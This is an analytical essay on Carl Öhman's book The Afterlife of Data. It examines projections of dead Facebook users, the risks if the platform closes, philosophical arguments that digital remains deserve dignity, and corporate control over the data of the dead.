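# Carl Öhman's The Afterlife of Data: the data of the dead and the power of the firms that hold them

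## The research that led to the book

*The Afterlife of Data* is a 200-page book by Carl Öhman, a Swedish political scientist at Uppsala University. The University of Chicago Press published it in April 2024. Öhman argues that the data people leave behind when they die are a kind of human remains and deserve comparable care. He also sees the data of all the dead together as an archive of human life in the 21st century. A few technology firms now control that archive, and he wants new institutions to share the power over it.

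Researchers call the data of the dead "digital remains". The term covers things people made on purpose, such as photographs, posts and messages, as well as the searches, clicks and locations that companies recorded without their noticing. Much of Öhman's early work concerns Facebook. Relatives who report a death can ask the company to delete the account or keep it as a memorialised profile, which friends can still visit. Users can also choose in advance to have their account deleted after death, or name a legacy contact, who will look after the memorialised profile but cannot read the private messages. Many accounts are never deleted or memorialised. Rachel Connolly described such profiles in *Ghosts in the Network*, a 2019 piece for the London Review of Books, and noted that their dead owners still appear among Facebook's suggested party guests. She wrote that nobody, probably not even Facebook,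 knows how many dead users the network has.

The book builds on Öhman's Oxford doctoral thesis, according to Uppsala University's *Researcher wants to see shared power over data of deceased*, a May 2024 interview with him. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Carl Öhman* lists a 2016 master's thesis on the digital afterlife industry, the firms that earn money from digital remains, and doctoral studies from 2017 to 2020 under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He and Floridi proposed that such firms adopt the kind of rules that museums apply to human remains, the institute reported. His doctoral thesis, *The post-mortal condition* (2020), combines five studies. Two deal with commercial and ideological interests in the data of the dead, two use statistics to project how much of it will accumulate and what risks follow, and one examines what it means for a dead person to be "present" online.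 In the thesis, Öhman complained that earlier scholars had mostly studied how people experience online death and had neglected the large-scale questions.

### Counting the dead on Facebook

Scholars of online death, including Öhman, used to justify their subject by its presumed size, and journalists had already guessed at a year when Facebook would have more dead users than living ones. Öhman and David Watson, a fellow doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to estimate the numbers properly in *Are the dead taking over Facebook?* (2019).

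Öhman and Watson combined United Nations projections with Facebook user counts. The projections give the expected deaths and total population in each five-year age group, for every country, up to 2100. The user counts came from Facebook's Audience Insights page, a tool for advertisers that showed how many people of each age in each country used the network at least once a month. Öhman and Watson collected these counts with a script and got a total of 1.43 billion users.

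The calculation itself is simple. For each country, age and year, they multiplied the number of users by the death rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country has 1 million Facebook users aged 70 and that 3% of people that age die within the year. That makes 30,000 new dead profiles. The remaining 970,000 users go into next year's calculation as 71-year-olds, with the death rate of that age:

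users aged *a* in year *t* = users aged *a* − 1 in year *t* − 1 × (1 − their death rate)

Repeating the step for every age and every year to 2100, and adding up the countries, gives the world total.

The raw data had gaps that Öhman and Watson had to fill. Facebook gave ranges instead of exact counts (between 15 and 20 million Indian users aged 25, for instance), so they took the midpoint. It also put everyone over 64 into a single group, which is a problem for a study of death, so they fitted a smooth curve to the younger ages and extended it to an assumed zero users at age 100.

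They could not tell from the data how many people would join in future, so they ran the model under two extreme assumptions and expected the truth to lie in between. In the no-growth scenario, nobody joins after 2018, and existing users leave only by dying. In the growth scenario, the network expands in every country by 13% a year, the rate Facebook had recently reported, until everybody has an account. Their results were as follows.

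| Öhman and Watson's projection | No new users after 2018 | 13% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Users who die by 2100 | 1.4 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Dead outnumber the living | in about 50 years | not this century |
| Asia's share of the dead | 43.6% | 41.6% |
| Africa's share | 9.8% | 36.4% |
| Europe's share | 18.2% | 8.5% |
| Dead profiles in India | 208 million | 784 million |
| Dead profiles in the United States | 116 million | 112 million |

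If no new users join, annual deaths among users rise to a peak of just over 29 million in 2077. Total deaths pass 500 million in 2060 and 1 billion in 2079, and by 2100, 98% of the people who were on Facebook in 2018 have died. With 13% growth, the total is three and a half times as large, but the living still outnumber the dead in 2100. Öhman and Watson expected the two groups to become equal in size in the first decades of the 22nd century.

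In both scenarios most of the dead come from outside the West, a finding the two men wanted to highlight because scholars had concentrated on North America and Europe. The figures for single countries are less reliable. In the growth scenario Nigeria comes second to India, with over 6% of the world's dead profiles, and Niger ends the century with about 127 million dead profiles, more than the United States. That ranking depends on long-range population forecasts and on the assumption that practically every adult in Niger will join. The American figure is also slightly lower with growth than without. More members cannot mean fewer deaths, so the difference must be an artefact of the estimates, and it is well within their margin of error.

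Öhman and Watson acknowledged their study's limitations. They treated Facebook's users as representative of each country's population. People with internet access tend to be richer and better educated, and therefore to live longer, so the model may overstate deaths in developing countries. They had no data on users under 18. They left out everyone who had died before 2018, so the real total is higher than theirs by an unknown amount. They also did not account for changes in habits, such as families deleting profiles more often, or for Facebook going bankrupt.

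The user counts were doubtful too. Plaintiffs had sued Facebook, alleging that it inflated them to overcharge advertisers, and Connolly pointed out that in 2017 the company had offered advertisers an audience of 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, when the census had only 31 million. The published margins of error, about 11 million either way on the 1.4 billion and 97 million on the 4.9 billion, measure only how well the curves fit. The United Nations and Facebook supplied no margins for the underlying data. The choice of growth rate alone changes the estimate by 3.5 billion.

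### When the dead outnumber the living

The study's most widely repeated finding was the date when the dead would outnumber the living on Facebook. Live Science stated the year 2070 as fact in the headline of *Facebook Will Be Littered with More 'Zombie' Profiles Than Living Ones*. The publisher's page for *The Afterlife of Data* has the line "Sooner than we think, the dead will outnumber the living on Facebook". Öhman told Uppsala University in 2024 that he and Watson had calculated it would happen "in three to four decades". In an essay for Time that August, he wrote a little more cautiously that it may happen as soon as the 2060s.

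All of these leave out the condition that Facebook gains no new users. Öhman and Watson call that scenario "highly unlikely" in the paper. They wrote that for growth to stop completely in 2019, something far more ruinous would have to happen than the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Their own summary, *Are we outsourcing the curation of history to Facebook?* (Öhman and Watson, 2019), and the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Digital graveyards*, both tied the year 2070 to the scenario without new users, so the condition was lost in later retellings.

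If nobody new joins Facebook, the date when its dead users outnumber the living depends little on Facebook itself, because any closed group of people with the same ages and nationalities would reach that point in the same year. In a group of 1.43 billion, it comes once half have died, which is about 715 million deaths. The projected total is 500 million deaths by 2060 and 1 billion by 2079, so the halfway point falls around 2070. "Three to four decades" is therefore too early even if nobody joins, since there would still be nearly two living users for each dead one in 2060.

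New users raise the number of dead in the long run, since everyone who joins will die, but they postpone the crossover because they count among the living for decades first. If a network starts with 1,000 users, half of whom will have died in fifty years, and nobody else joins, the crossover comes in year fifty. If 1,000 twenty-year-olds join in year forty, almost all of them will still be alive in year fifty, and the network will have about 500 dead and 1,500 living users. Eventually it will have 2,000 dead users instead of 1,000.

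Facebook has kept growing, but by far less than 13% a year. It had 2.6 billion monthly users in April 2020, according to *What if Facebook goes down?* (Öhman and Aggarwal, 2020), and 3.07 billion at the end of 2023, according to Statista. That is growth of between 4% and 5% a year, and only 3% in the last year. The 2023 count is the latest official monthly figure because Facebook's parent company, Meta, then stopped publishing separate user numbers for Facebook. In April 2026 Meta told investors that Facebook's daily and monthly users were still increasing, but gave no figure. In July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said only that Facebook had had more than 2 billion daily users "for a while now". Meta still reports a combined daily figure, 3.64 billion people according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), but this includes Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it doesn't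 show whether Facebook itself is growing.

So the condition behind the 2070 date failed almost at once, and if Facebook goes on as it has, its dead users should come to outnumber the living later than that. How much later is hard to say. Growth cannot continue for ever, and even a network that only replaces its dead with new members will eventually have more dead than living, provided it keeps the profiles. If people typically die sixty years after joining, that will take very roughly sixty years from when membership levels off.

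The no-growth scenario assumes that no living user leaves Facebook. If young people abandoned it in large numbers, the number of living users would fall faster than through deaths alone, and the dead might form the majority before 2070. The scenario gives a minimum number of dead under its assumptions, but not the earliest date at which they could outnumber the living.

The absolute number holds up much better. Even with no growth after 2018, the projection gives half a billion dead users by 2060, and Facebook has since added a great many users who will also die. Öhman and Watson considered an exact estimate "almost beside the point" for this reason. Öhman's later arguments do not all depend on the same figure. To call the profiles a historical record, he needs only that there are very many of them. His warning that a company funded by advertisements will struggle because the dead do not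 click on them depends on the ratio of dead to living users, so continued growth weakens this argument.

### If Facebook closes

The projection also assumes that Facebook, or something like it, will still exist. In 2020 Öhman and the legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal dropped that assumption and examined what would happen to everyone's data if the platform shut down. They thought this unlikely to happen soon, because the company was in good health. But social networks can fail while people still use them. Google+ had users when Google closed it, and Friendster, an early network, was rapidly losing North Americans while its numbers in South East Asia were rising fast. Öhman and Aggarwal noted that Facebook drew over 98% of its revenue from advertising, which privacy laws could make less profitable, and that teenagers in its richest markets preferred other apps. Once people start to leave a network,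 it becomes less useful to those who stay, so a decline can speed up suddenly.

What happens to users' data depends on how a platform ends. Öhman and Aggarwal considered a closure the more plausible case, in which the parent company survives and switches off one product. The company could keep the data to train its models and to profile people on its other services, while users who could no longer see their old pages assumed that the data no longer existed. If someone opened an Instagram account in 2030, for example, the company might profile her using Facebook posts she believed had been deleted years before.

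When a company becomes insolvent, a legal process either reorganises it, typically by selling some of its assets, or winds it up. The data then become an asset for sale. One bidder might buy all the data, several might divide them, or nobody might want them, in which case the archive would disappear.

Öhman and Aggarwal grouped the people at risk by the kind of harm they would suffer, so one person can belong to several groups. The first group is dependent communities, the places and trades that could not easily do without Facebook. The most striking case is Laos, where Google had not yet properly indexed the Lao language and Facebook was in effect the web. The second group is existing users, who would lose photographs and conversations and would no longer know clearly whom to hold accountable for their data. European law lets people download what they have uploaded, but the download leaves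 out conversations and pictures in which somebody else tagged them.

The third group is non-users, above all the dead. The European Union's data protection regulation does not apply to dead people, although Denmark, Spain and Italy had added some protection. So in an insolvency, a buyer would need the consent of living users, but in most countries would not need the consent of a dead user's family. An enemy of the deceased could buy the profile to damage their reputation, and a company could mine it for information about living relatives. The fourth group is future generations, who would lose a historical source. Even if a closure destroyed no data, they would have no access to it, because it would remain inside the company.

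Öhman and Aggarwal used the end of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of the 2018 scandal, to illustrate how little such an archive might sell for. When administrators put the firm's business and intellectual property up for sale, the highest bid was £1. This is limited evidence, because Öhman and Aggarwal only assumed that the sale included Facebook users' personal data, and the firm's reputation was ruined by then. They also conceded in a footnote that customer data had been valued more highly in other insolvencies, such as that of the casino group Caesars. The case does show that an archive's market price can be a very poor guide to what it might be worth to a historian.

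Their main remedy is modeled on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to identify "systemically important" banks, meaning those whose collapse would drag down much of the economy, and to require them to plan for their own failure. Öhman and Aggarwal proposed a matching category of systemically important technological institutions, which would also have to plan for their own end. A regulator could speed up a platform's insolvency process, order it to keep essential services such as messaging or user groups running for the communities that rely on them, or help move those services to another provider.

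BG Davis rejected the premise in a comment under the article, calling Facebook "utterly non-essential" and predicting that its disappearance would disturb a few groups for a limited time. That may well be right for most rich countries, where people have other ways to reach each other and find the news. Davis's view is harder to defend for Laos, though the evidence there comes from one master's dissertation. The banking analogy also has a problem, which Öhman and Aggarwal acknowledged only in general terms. Customers of a failing bank mostly want their money back, which a regulator can arrange by moving their accounts elsewhere, but people use a social network for contact with each other, and an order to keep the service running cannot make them stay.

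The proposal also does little for dead users, because they do not need a messaging service. Öhman and Aggarwal therefore added legal protection for dead users' data and a pledge by companies to preserve their archives as world heritage. Öhman returned to the question of a failing Facebook in the book's fourth chapter.

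## The book's case that the dead's data are remains and a common archive

Anyone who wants to protect the data of dead people has to explain why, since the dead will never notice what happens to it. In *The Afterlife of Data* Öhman gives his reasons mainly in the first, second and fifth chapters. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. When people first settled down, they kept their dead close to them. Modern societies moved the dead out of sight, and the internet is bringing them back.
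2. Personal data are part of a person, much as a body is. People do not merely own them.
3. The data that remain at death are therefore a kind of corpse, an "informational corpse".
4. The living owe a corpse dignity, and they can wrong a dead person who feels nothing.
5. The remains of very many people together form an archive of ordinary lives such as no earlier generation left behind.
6. The dead stay present to everyone through their data, so looking after it is a task for all of society, including people who have lost nobody.

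Öhman makes two arguments, which are easier to judge separately. One is about what the living owe to each dead person, and the other is about what everybody would lose if the archive disappeared.

### The new Natufians

Öhman named the book's opening section after the Natufians, who lived in the eastern Mediterranean roughly 15,000 to 11,500 years ago and were among the first humans to stay in one place. Nomads had to leave their dead behind. The Natufians could bury theirs in or beside their homes, and they decorated the skulls of relatives, according to the reading notes on the book in Christopher Wink's *What happens to our digital remains after we die?*

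Writing and photography later made the dead portable by preserving their words and faces. Modern societies then began to hide death. *Beyond the Data*, 421's review of the Spanish edition, summarises Öhman's account that the dead went to separate places, which people had to visit to be near them. Online, the dead appear without being sought, as when Connolly found dead Facebook users among the suggested guests for a party. Inside Higher Ed's review of the book explains that Floridi coined "onlife" for a world in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline. If people now live partly on the internet, the dead in a sense share a home with the living again.

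Öhman calls this the "post-mortal condition", a term he modelled on the title of Jean-François Lyotard's *The Postmodern Condition*. In *The post-mortal condition* he defined it as a way of being with the dead in which they keep a personal presence where the living spend their time, though he does not mean that anyone becomes immortal.

The comparison with the Natufians proves little. They kept their own relatives deliberately and with ritual, whereas most dead people's profiles are still online because nobody deleted them, and many of the people who come across one never knew its owner. It is also unclear how often people come across them. Katie Shilton, who reviewed the book for Science in *Data, Death, and What Comes Next* (2024), doubted that the digital dead are present enough to disrupt a civilisation. Even if they were, Öhman could not establish how to treat a dead stranger's search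 history from the habits of the first settlers, and would need a claim about what the data are.

### Data as a body

In what Öhman describes as the American tradition, people own their personal data as they own a car. In the European tradition of privacy, data are part of who somebody is. Öhman adopts the European view, following Floridi, who wrote that data are ours in the sense of "our body" rather than "our car". The difference matters at death because a car simply passes to the heirs.

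In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), Öhman and Floridi argued that a person's identity consists of information, such as memories, biometric data, search history and social data, which together make up an "informational body". They connected the idea to Karl Marx, who called the things that people produce their "inorganic body" and thought that workers became strangers to themselves when they lost control of it. On Floridi's theory, a person suffers a similar loss when somebody else alters or copies their data. In the book, Öhman extends the comparison to the dead and writes that the corpus of information they leave is "not just etymologically, but also conceptually analogous to the corpse".

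A corpse is not an ordinary possession, and most people think it deserves respect. In *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry* (2018), Öhman and Floridi therefore asked readers not to regard digital remains merely as "a chattel or an estate". The Oxford Internet Institute explained in its summary that such remains have inherent value, so firms must not use them solely for profit. This is close to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being merely as a means, though Öhman and Floridi did not conclude that the remains are untouchable.

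One affecting example in the book comes from a YouTube comment, which Nilou Davoudi also recounts in *The End is Trending*. Ten years after his father's death, a young man switched on the old Xbox his father had used to play a rally game. The game saves the record lap and shows it as a transparent "ghost" car for the next player to race against, and the record was still his father's. Beating the ghost would have replaced it, so the son took care not to.

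A saved lap has no market value, and it is more intimate than a portrait because the car repeats the turns that the father made. Öhman understandably wants a stronger word for it than property. But if the son had won, he would have been the one to suffer the loss of the lap, not his father. A widow may feel the same about losing a wedding ring, which is certainly property. The story shows how much remains can mean to the living, but someone who thinks of data as property can readily accept that.

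The step from body to corpse also has a gap. Floridi understands dignity as people remaining masters of their own lives and identities, which the dead cannot do. Öhman and Floridi answered that a breach of privacy violates someone's dignity even if they are unaware of it, so dignity cannot depend on awareness. That is true of the living, but a living person who is unaware of a breach still has a life to direct, unlike a dead person.

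Some data are also much less like a body than others. Öhman and Floridi themselves thought that a firm holding only someone's bank credentials could do less to distort the dead person than one holding a lifetime of social data. Nobody treats the hair and skin that living bodies shed as human remains, and perhaps a good part of what companies record about their users is similar.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

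The Greek philosopher Diogenes supposedly asked his friends to throw his body over the city wall for the dogs, since he would not be there to mind. Simon Ings retells the story in his review, *Will the photo of your lost loved one be replaced by a chatty robot?* (The Spectator Australia, 2024). The philosopher James Stacey Taylor defended a similar conclusion in *The Myth of Posthumous Harm* (2005). On this view, a harm has to happen to somebody, and after a death there is nobody left to harm.

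Öhman's reply combines two ideas. He takes the first from Thomas Nagel, who pointed out that some bad things are feelings, such as pain or disappointment, while others are facts about how people relate to one another. If a man's friends mock him behind his back, they have betrayed him, and the betrayal is bad even if he never finds out.

The other idea comes from Patrick Stokes, a philosopher who distinguishes selves from persons. A self is the subject that has experiences, and it ends at death. A person is whoever other people know and remember, or in the book's words, the "narrative object that we refer to when speaking of someone" in the third person. A person can outlast the self that produced it, so slandering a dead woman still wrongs a person, although she has no self to feel it.

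Nagel's point is persuasive, but a follower of Diogenes can agree that unfelt betrayal harms a living man and still ask who the victim is once he has died. The answer then depends on Stokes's persons, and it is doubtful that a narrative object can have interests. People also talk about Sherlock Holmes in the third person, and nobody wrongs him by spreading lies about him. Öhman can answer that no self ever produced Holmes. But then it seems to matter that somebody once lived and cared about certain things, and if so, it is simpler to say that the victim is the woman as she was when alive. She wanted her letters left unread, and if somebody reads them in 2040, her wish goes unfulfilled even if no part of her has survived.

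The prayer app Du3a, another of the book's examples, fits this simpler account well. It posts prayers from its users' Twitter accounts and keeps posting after they die. Some Muslims believe that spreading religious teachings can help them in the afterlife. If a man signs up for that reason and the company stops his prayers the day after his funeral, many people would say that it has let him down, without having to decide what sort of object he has become. Diogenes would still disagree. The revulsion that most people feel at his request shows only that most people believe the dead can be wronged, though Ings takes it as a sign that they can be.

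Öhman therefore refutes the claim that there is no harm without feeling, but he does not establish that the dead person still exists to be harmed. For most practical purposes he may not need to. Living people care what will happen to their letters and photographs, which gives the rest of us a reason to respect their wishes after they die. But if the duty rests on wishes, then throwing Diogenes to the dogs, as he asked, does him no wrong, and a person's request to have their data deleted is a strong reason to delete it.

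### A daughter's account and a friend's papers

In January 2011 a 14-year-old German girl joined Facebook with her parents' consent. In December 2012 an underground train hit and killed her. Her mother tried to log in with the girl's password, but somebody had reported the death and Facebook had memorialised the profile, so the password no longer worked. The parents wanted to know whether their daughter had been suicidal, and needed information to defend themselves against the train driver's claim for damages. A Berlin court ruled in their favour. An appeal court then sided with Facebook, ruling that telecommunications secrecy protected the messages.

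Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided for the parents in *Digitaler Nachlass* (2018). DW's *German court says parents can inherit Facebook data* (2018) correctly reported that the data should pass to heirs like books and letters, but the judges reached this result through the girl's contract with Facebook. They held that the contract passed to her heirs, along with her right to open the account and read its contents. Facebook's rules on memorialised profiles could not prevent this because they appeared only in its help pages. Even as part of the contract, the rules would have been unfair, because they would have created what the judges called a "Datenfriedhof", a data cemetery that only Facebook could enter.

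The judges saw no reason to treat digital diaries and private letters differently from paper ones, which heirs receive. They also couldn't think of anyone who could sensibly sort a whole account into private and financial contents. They reasoned that the girl's friends, like anyone who sends a letter, had to expect that other people might one day read their messages. The judges left open whether a company could exclude inheritance in its terms of use. The German government later told the Bundestag that it saw no need to change inheritance law.

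The ruling seems to go against Öhman, who, according to 421, rejects the idea that digital remains are objects for heirs to receive. But the court also considered a right that German law derives from human dignity and that protects people's standing after death. Close relatives can enforce it, for example by demanding that someone retract a statement. The judges found that this right did not stop heirs from reading even the most personal contents. German law thus recognises the dignity of the dead and still lets heirs have their private papers, which suggests that the choice between treating data like a car and treating it like a body is too simple.

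The girl's chats are also a problem for the comparison with a corpse, because a body belongs to one person and her chats belonged partly to her friends, who were still alive.

Öhman's model for handling remains is Max Brod, the friend to whom Franz Kafka left his papers. Kafka, who died in 1924, had asked for all of them to be "burned unread and to the last page", as The Nation's *Who Owns Kafka?* quotes him. Brod refused, and published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* between 1925 and 1927. Judith Butler writes in the London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka* that Brod brought out the collected works in 1935 and then put most of the remaining papers away in suitcases, perhaps out of respect for Kafka's wish not to see them published. As Ings describes Öhman's interpretation, Brod placed the interests of "Kafka", the informational body, above those of Franz, his dead friend.

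I find no way to read this as a simple case of respect for the dead.

Öhman and Floridi had based dignity on a person's control over their own identity, and Kafka had exercised that control about as clearly as anyone could. To side with Brod, Öhman has to say that the Kafka the world remembers has his own interests, and that these can outweigh the man's instructions. Öhman introduced the distinction between self and person to protect the dead, but here it allows the living to overrule them. A company could use the same argument to claim that a more charming chatbot serves the public image of the woman it imitates.

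Kafka is also an unusual case, because millions of readers have gained from Brod's decision. It is harder to see what could outweigh an ordinary user's request for deletion, unless her data matter as part of a larger archive.

### From single remains to an archive

Öhman's case for the archive is that data that are trivial on their own become valuable in bulk, in a way that money does not measure. He and Watson had already argued this in 2019. A historian could learn almost nothing from one person's shopping list, but a million lists from the same week would show what people ate and what they could afford.

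Older archives mostly hold what somebody with power thought worth writing down. Wink notes that Öhman cites the historian Bettany Hughes, who estimates that women make up just 0.5% of the historical figures known by name. Digital recording has changed the decision from what is important enough to record to what is unimportant enough to destroy. Öhman also mentions the archaeologist Richard Meadow, who treats rubbish as evidence of how people behaved. Searches and clicks have a similar advantage, since few people produce them with posterity in mind.

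In a 2025 interview carried on the Intelligence Squared podcast (2026), Öhman asked listeners to imagine having data this detailed on Germany in the 1930s, or Napoleon's private messages to his officers on the night before a battle. Messages from Napoleon's soldiers would add far more than his own, because historians already have tens of thousands of his letters.

Öhman exaggerated when he told Uppsala University that his generation will leave "an almost complete archive of human life in the 21st century". Internet access is uneven, and people who are rarely online leave few traces, a problem he discusses in the book as "structural amnesia".

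Much of the material is also not a simple record of human behaviour. In *Prayer-Bots and Religious Worship on Twitter*, Öhman and colleagues put the output of the prayer app Du3a alone at 1.9 million tweets a day, from living and dead users together. For comparison, they cited a study that had collected 205,000 tweets with the hashtag #egypt on its busiest day around the Arab Spring. A future historian who simply counted tweets would find more than nine times as many from Du3a in a day as that study collected.

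The archive still has value. Every archive has gaps, and the older ones left out most of humanity. In his 2023 talk *The Ethics of Our Digital Afterlives*, Öhman called the data of the dead "the heritage of the 21st century", a claim that does not require the archive to be complete.

### Privacy against preservation

One can accept that the data of the dead are a common archive and still reject the idea that they are an informational corpse. Historians value parish registers, tax rolls and rubbish heaps, and nobody regards those as parts of dead people's bodies. If digital remains are a corpse, the living must treat them with dignity even when they would teach a historian nothing. Joining the two arguments helps Öhman, because the corpse argument gives a reason not to treat the archive as mere raw material, and the archive argument gives strangers a reason to care about it. But the two arguments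 can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

Many people would rather leave no data behind. Öhman and Floridi themselves cited a 2014 study by Grimm and Chiasson in which a majority of users preferred to have their information destroyed after death. Stephanie Hare, who interviewed Öhman for Intelligence Squared, told him that her work was her legacy and that she would love her personal data to be gone. If dignity means control over one's own identity, these wishes should count. Honoring them would remove a large part of the archive, and the loss would not be random, since a careful politician would presumably delete more than a careless teenager.

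Öhman conceded in the interview that the privacy of the dead conflicts with the historical value of their data, but said that this was no reason to surrender the question to technology companies. His answer addresses who should decide, but not how they should resolve the conflict. He went further when Hare asked about a passage in the book on the advantages of studying the dead instead of the living, replying that there is "an ethical imperative to study the past" and that earlier generations should allow research on their digital footprints. The obvious advantage of studying the dead is that it cannot hurt them, and Diogenes held a similar view.

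The data of the dead can still hurt their living relatives, as Öhman and Aggarwal had warned. In the book, Öhman gives the example of DNA that people have uploaded to genealogy sites. This DNA also holds clues to their family's health. Some limits on access would therefore make sense even if the dead had no claims.

The comparison with a corpse leaves room for compromise. Museums keep human bones and medical schools dissect bodies, under rules meant to preserve dignity, so respecting the dead need not mean destroying their data. Britain keeps its census returns closed for a hundred years, by which time nearly everyone in them has died. A similar delay for private messages would protect the living and still let historians read them eventually. No compromise is possible with someone who wanted nobody to read their messages, and by choosing Brod as his model, Öhman suggests that such wishes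 should sometimes be overridden.

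## The book's case against corporate control and its proposals for shared governance

Kafka's papers went to a friend who had known him for years and admired his work, but most people's data will stay with companies that never knew them. In the third and fourth chapters, Öhman explains why he does not trust those companies to decide alone what to keep. He thinks that even a well-meaning company will keep the data of the dead while they bring in money, and will sooner or later have a reason to get rid of them.

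### How companies come to hold the data of the dead

The digital afterlife industry offers services designed to deal with death. In *Digital remains should be treated like physical ones*, Floridi and Öhman (2018) sorted its firms into four kinds. Information management services help people arrange what will happen to their accounts and files. Posthumous messaging services send messages after a customer's death, and online memorial services offer pages for mourning. Re-creation services use a dead person's data to generate new messages in that person's style, for example through a chatbot. Floridi and Öhman considered re-creation the greatest threat to the privacy of the dead, though the big platforms had not yet taken it up in 2018.

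Most people who die have never used such a service, but companies still end up with their data. In a passage he posted on The Page 99 Test, a blog where authors discuss a single page of their books, Öhman writes that all businesses that hold users' personal data will eventually "become stewards of their digital remains", whether they mean to or not. A business can then pay to destroy the data or find a use for them, and Öhman expects any rational company to look for a use.

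The dead are useful to a social network because they keep the living on it. Öhman compares Facebook to a cemetery, which may not earn much itself but ties people to the place where their relatives lie. Someone who might otherwise close her account keeps it because her brother's page is there. Christian Fuchs, a media scholar, regards time spent on such platforms as a kind of unpaid labour, since the company sells users' attention to advertisers. Wink notes that the book also cites Magdalena Kania's term for the part of this labour that mourners do, "digital mourning labor".

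Keeping the data of the dead also costs the company money. Öhman and Watson pointed out that storage is fairly cheap, but somebody has to replace old hardware, convert outdated file formats and keep the data in order. If the data ever costs more than it brings in, a company that follows its own interest will delete it. Öhman and Watson thought Facebook had so far found it worth keeping, whereas Twitter preferred to delete it.

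The problem gets worse with time, because the commercial value of a dead person's data is likely to fall just as its historical value rises. A woman who dies in 2025 may have hundreds of friends who visit her page for a few years. By 2085 most of them will be dead too, and hardly anyone will come to mourn her, but a historian may only then become interested in her.

Companies can also have other reasons to delete data. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose in advance who should receive their data if they stop using their account. In 2023, Google announced that it would delete personal accounts that nobody had used for two years. It gave security as the reason, because abandoned accounts are easier to hijack, but the policy also erases dead users' correspondence.

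Brian Lavoie, who studied the economics of digital preservation, distinguished three roles that help explain why a market may preserve too little. The rights holder decides what may happen to the material, the archive looks after it, and the beneficiary benefits from it. A woman who pays to store her own photographs online is both rights holder and beneficiary, and she will keep paying as long as the pictures are worth more to her than the fee. Lavoie saw a danger when the rights holder also runs the archive but someone else benefits. Öhman and Watson placed Facebook in this position. It bears the whole cost of preservation, while much of the benefit goes to historians and people not yet born, who cannot pay for it now.

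Stewart Pearson, a commenter under *What if Facebook goes down?*, objected to the idea that Facebook's data form an essential archive, arguing that they are valuable only while they are current and that their value "will rapidly evaporate". But if he is right about their commercial value, Facebook would have less reason to keep the data, which strengthens Öhman's case for fearing deletion.

Training AI models, a use Öhman and Watson already mentioned in 2019, could give companies a more lasting reason to keep old posts. But a company that regards its archive as an advantage over competitors may preserve it carefully and never let historians use it.

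### What a user is worth

The incentive to preserve data also differs by country. According to Wink's notes, Öhman writes that the average North American user is worth $53.56 to Facebook and the average African user only $2.77, although their data cost the same to store.

These figures need some correction. Notesmatic's *Facebook Average Revenue per User from the US & Canada* gives $53.56 as the revenue per user in those two countries for the last quarter of 2020. The $2.77 is from the same quarter but covers Facebook's whole "Rest of World" region, which, according to the company's 2020 annual report, includes Latin America and the Middle East as well as Africa. Both amounts are revenue, not profit, and cover only three months.

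The gap is still real. In the last quarter of 2023, the two figures were $68.44 and $4.50, according to Meta's annual report, and the four quarters of that year add up to about $227 and $16. The quarterly ratio had fallen from 19 to 15 since 2020, but the difference in dollars had grown.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how this could affect what survives. Suppose visits to a dead user's profile bring in 1% of the revenue from a living user in the same region, and keeping the profile costs 50 cents a year. At 2023 rates, a dead American's profile would earn $2.27 a year and a dead Nigerian's about 16 cents. A company that considered only profit would keep the American's profile and delete the Nigerian's. In Öhman and Watson's growth scenario, more than a third of Facebook's dead in 2100 are African, so the archive would become much less global.

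There is no evidence that Facebook selects profiles in this way, and doing so would cause outrage. Since the main expense is running whole systems, a company is more likely to close a service in places where it earns little. Öhman and Aggarwal mention a service that outlasted its closure elsewhere in one country, though they do not attribute this to revenue. Yahoo closed most of GeoCities, its web hosting service, in 2009, but a separate subsidiary kept the Japanese part open until 2019.

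Öhman also considers having families pay for the upkeep of profiles, as many do for graves. This would distort the record too, because the profiles of people with richer or more devoted relatives would survive more often.

### Facebook's record so far

Facebook has treated its dead users better than this theory might suggest. It removed advertisements from memorialised profiles, and Jed Brubaker and Vanessa Callison-Burch described in a 2016 paper how the company had designed the legacy contact. Öhman and Watson acknowledged that the company had considered the ethics of its policy carefully. In the book, according to Wink, Öhman also thinks Facebook has handled digital remains well.

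He and Watson added that removing the advertisements may itself be good business. It keeps customers' goodwill, and people who stay on Facebook because of a dead relative will still see advertisements elsewhere on the site. That is plausible, but if the profit motive explains both putting advertisements on a dead person's page and taking them off, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

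Facebook's rules or owners could change, which is a better reason not to rely on its good conduct. The legacy contact is also a short-term arrangement, and Öhman and Aggarwal asked what happens when that person dies too.

### Who controls the record of #MeToo

Even a company that never deletes its archive poses a danger, because it can decide who may see it. Öhman's example is #MeToo, the movement in which women publicly described sexual harassment and assault, largely on Twitter. He told Uppsala University that researchers have found it increasingly difficult to access the posts since Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, in 2022. In Öhman's view, Musk therefore "owns the entire #metoo movement" and in a few decades will control a large part of society's digital past.

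Öhman and Watson quoted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the ruling party controls the past by controlling all records. Wink notes a real example from the book of how far such control can go, in which some Chinese censors knew so little about the events on Tiananmen Square that they accidentally let references to them through. X has nothing like that power, because newspapers and court files also document #MeToo, and most of the women who posted are still alive to tell their stories again or delete their posts. But newspapers mostly covered famous men and their accusers, so historians depend heavily on X for the posts of thousands of unknown women.

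The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since allowed vetted researchers to request data from very large platforms, including X and Facebook. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The act is of limited use to historians, however, because it is meant for research on "systemic risks" in the European Union, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. A scholar of #MeToo might qualify, since the act lists gender-based violence among these risks, but someone studying how people talked about their jobs in 2017 probably would not. The act also does not require platforms to preserve old posts.

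### Why Öhman rejects a single world archive

If companies cannot be trusted with the archive, a public institution could take it over. Twitter tried something like this in 2010, when it gave its archive of tweets to the US Library of Congress. In December 2017 the library announced that it would stop collecting every tweet, and it had still not opened the collection to researchers.

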